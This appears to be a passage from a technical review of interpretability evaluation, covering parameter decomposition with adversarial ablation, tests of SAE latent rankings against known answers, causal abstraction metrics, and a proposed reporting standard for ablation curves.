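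In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq and colleagues turn their definition of importance, as what one cannot ablate, into a training method. They split each weight matrix into matrices of rank one and train small networks to predict the importance $g$ of each of these pieces on each input. A training step works as follows:

1. Predict $g$ for every piece.
2. Multiply each piece by a random number between its $g$ and 1.
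3. Run the resulting model and compare its output with the original model's.
4. Adjust the pieces and the predictions to reduce the difference, plus a penalty on the total importance.

Another term keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. The penalty pushes every importance towards 0, and the comparison in step 3 raises it again for pieces that the output depends on.

They tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. One network stored five features in two dimensions, and the method recovered the five corresponding columns of weights with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost the correct lengths. However, the penalty must have the right strength. In another toy network, a weak penalty left several pieces important for one function, while a strong one pushed importances far below 1 and made the output less accurate.

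Random amounts rarely produce the worst combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary, a search by gradient ascent for the permitted amounts that change the output most. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. On average, only 205 of about 10,000 active pieces were important at each token. Random partial ablation of the rest raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, but the adversary did far more damage when it had more steps:

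| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Certain combinations of pieces that the method labels unimportant can therefore ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think it should be complete, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused pieces, as with the 100 parts above. They suggest requiring robustness to the combinations that researchers are likely to use, but admit that they have no fully satisfying answer.

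This test is much stricter than one cumulative curve, which removes whole units in a single order. It rules out a false explanation in which each prompt has its own invented piece that reproduces the model's output on that prompt. Removing all the other pieces together would leave the output intact, even though the pieces have nothing to do with how the model works. The test lets the other pieces stay in any combination, so they would interfere with the output. If a decomposition passes, researchers can also combine the important pieces from two prompts without spoiling the output on either, which helps them move from single prompts to global claims.

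The results are about pieces of weight matrices and don't show which SAE latents matter. The importance values also mostly separate important pieces from unimportant ones, without ranking the important ones. Bushnaq and colleagues propose ranking the pieces by training a network to predict how detailed a description must be before it has to include each one.

One could also test a ranking of SAE latents adversarially, by claiming that the latents below rank 50 don't matter on certain prompts and then searching for the partial removal of those latents that changes the output most. Twenty search steps would need about 20 forward and backward passes per batch of prompts. The search would test the cut-off at rank 50 but not the order above it.

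### Tests against known answers

None of these designs can show whether a ranking of latents in a language model is correct, because nobody knows the correct ranking. Researchers can check a ranking method only in cases where they know at least part of the correct ranking.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper compares a good SAE with a deliberately degraded one, matching each feature to the latent with the closest direction and then ablating that latent on inputs that contain only that feature. In the good SAE, all 22 features had a close match, but two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present. In the degraded SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of the matched latents were never active. Ablating any of these five latents had no effect.

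The two directions in the good SAE were almost perfect, with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had only one latent for each pair, which can be active for only one of the two features. Forcing that latent to a negative value still produced the other feature strongly. The latent is inactive on inputs with that other feature, so ablating it there has no effect, which could be mistaken for evidence that the feature itself has no effect. A simple safeguard is to check how often a latent is active when its supposed feature is present.

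These counts come from one training run per SAE, with one feature present at a time. The paper also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2-small, using a looser matching rule. Only seven concepts matched a latent, and one of those latents was never active for its concept, so the rate in real models remains very uncertain.

Shah and colleagues planted a known behaviour in a larger network by training an image classifier on data in which half the airplane images had a blue square. The classifier learned to treat the square as a sign of an airplane, and adding it to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used scores from their additive model to choose 25 of the 2,306 filters. Removing those filters raised accuracy on the images with the added square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point. Shah and colleagues clearly used the scores to find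 a set of filters responsible for the planted behaviour, but the correct order of the 25 is still unknown.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish valid higher-level descriptions of a system from invalid ones. They simulated ten systems with known higher-level descriptions, such as gas particles that follow a gas law, an old processor with a known instruction set, and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. They then made invalid versions of those descriptions.

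Metrics based on matching outputs or information content missed many of the errors, and metrics based on Sobol indices often rejected valid descriptions. In six further tests with subtle errors, the only metrics that caught every error were causal ones that also changed variables the description had left out. For a ranking of latents, the equivalent is to intervene on both the bottom and top latents.

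About 30 interventions were usually enough, but rare errors took more. If a description is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it takes about $3/p$ random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Likewise, if a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, it takes about 3,000 random tokens for the same chance of seeing it active at least once.

### Testing the curve itself

The main comparison by Méloux and colleagues doesn't include removal curves. Zhou and Shah's experiment with planted text is a closer test, though its units are words. In that experiment, searching for the best area found planted sentences no better than the plain gradient did.

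A similar test for latents would need networks with known latents and a known rule for the output. In some networks the latents should have additive effects, and in others they should include backups, chains or pairs that cancel. The researchers would define importance in advance, work out the correct ranking, and make wrong ones by swapping neighbours, swapping whole tiers or reversing the order. They would then count how often the correct ranking has a better area under the ablation curve than the wrong ones, and repeat the test with other replacement values and an imperfect dictionary.

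The toy models are small enough to do this by hand:

| Model | Definition of importance | Wrong orders with a worse area than the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects of 5, 3, 2 and 1 | Single-ablation effect or Shapley value | 23 of 23 |
| Either A or B suffices | Single-ablation effect | 2 of 4 |
| Either A or B suffices | Shapley value | 4 of 4 |
| Both A and B needed | Single-ablation effect or Shapley value | 2 of 4 |

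When effects add, ranking by area always gives the correct order. With an interaction between A and B, it does no better than chance in two of the three cases. These models have only three latents and unusually strong interactions, so we can't tell from the table how often the area would fail in a real network. But the results do show that the test has to include interactions, since the area would get a perfect score on a benchmark with only additive models.

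### A reporting standard for degradation curves

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines an ablation test on input features by the order of removal, the replacement values and the output measure. It also recommends separate curves for positive and negative scores, because the output should then move in a predictable direction. A test on latents must also specify the dictionary and the token positions.

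Results from Guo and colleagues show why every report should state token positions and replacement values. The gradient predicted a noticeable effect from zero ablation for 548 combinations of latent and task. In 213 of these, the latent was never active at the last token, the only one their probe used, so setting it to zero there changed nothing. Mean ablation avoided this problem because replacing an inactive latent with its average does change the activation.

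Here is a complete report for an invented experiment on subject–verb agreement:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Score | Gradient times activation, averaged over 400 prompts used only for scoring; the 50 latents with the highest positive scores |
| Dictionary | One TopK SAE at layer 20, with its size, sparsity and unexplained variance; 41 of the 50 latents have a close match in an SAE from another seed |
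| Replacement value | Zero, with the reconstruction error kept; same two tiers when the replacement comes from the same sentence with a singular subject made plural, or the reverse |
| Positions | Every token except the first |
| Output measure | Logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, on 400 new prompts; 4.0 in the intact model |
| Curve | Damage of 1.8 after 10 removals and 2.6 after 50 |
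| Controls | Damage of 0.6 for ten random latents from the 50, 0.2 for the bottom ten, and 0.1 for ten other active latents matched on edit size |
| Single-ablation effects | Average of 0.20 in the top ten and 0.03 in the next forty |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling the prompts 2,000 times: 1.6 to 2.0 for the damage after 10 removals, and 0.14 to 0.20 for the difference between the tiers' average single effects |
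| Interaction check | Single effects of all 50 add up to 3.2, against joint damage of 2.6; an additive model fitted to random subsets leaves 6% of the variance unexplained |
| Claim | On sentences like these, removing these ten latents together lowers the logit difference by about 1.8 points, and their average single-ablation effect is larger than that of the next forty |

With 200 random sets as controls and 384 random subsets for the interaction check, this takes about 700 model runs per prompt, or 280,000 in total. Most of these runs are for the controls and the interaction check, since the curve itself needs only three per prompt.

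Intervals computed by resampling prompts show how much the result might change with new sentences of the same kind. To support a claim about many tasks, researchers should resample the tasks instead, as Guo and colleagues did. The claim in the example leaves out the order within each tier because nothing in the table tests it. To claim that the third latent matters more than the fourth, the researchers would have to report an interval for the difference between the two.
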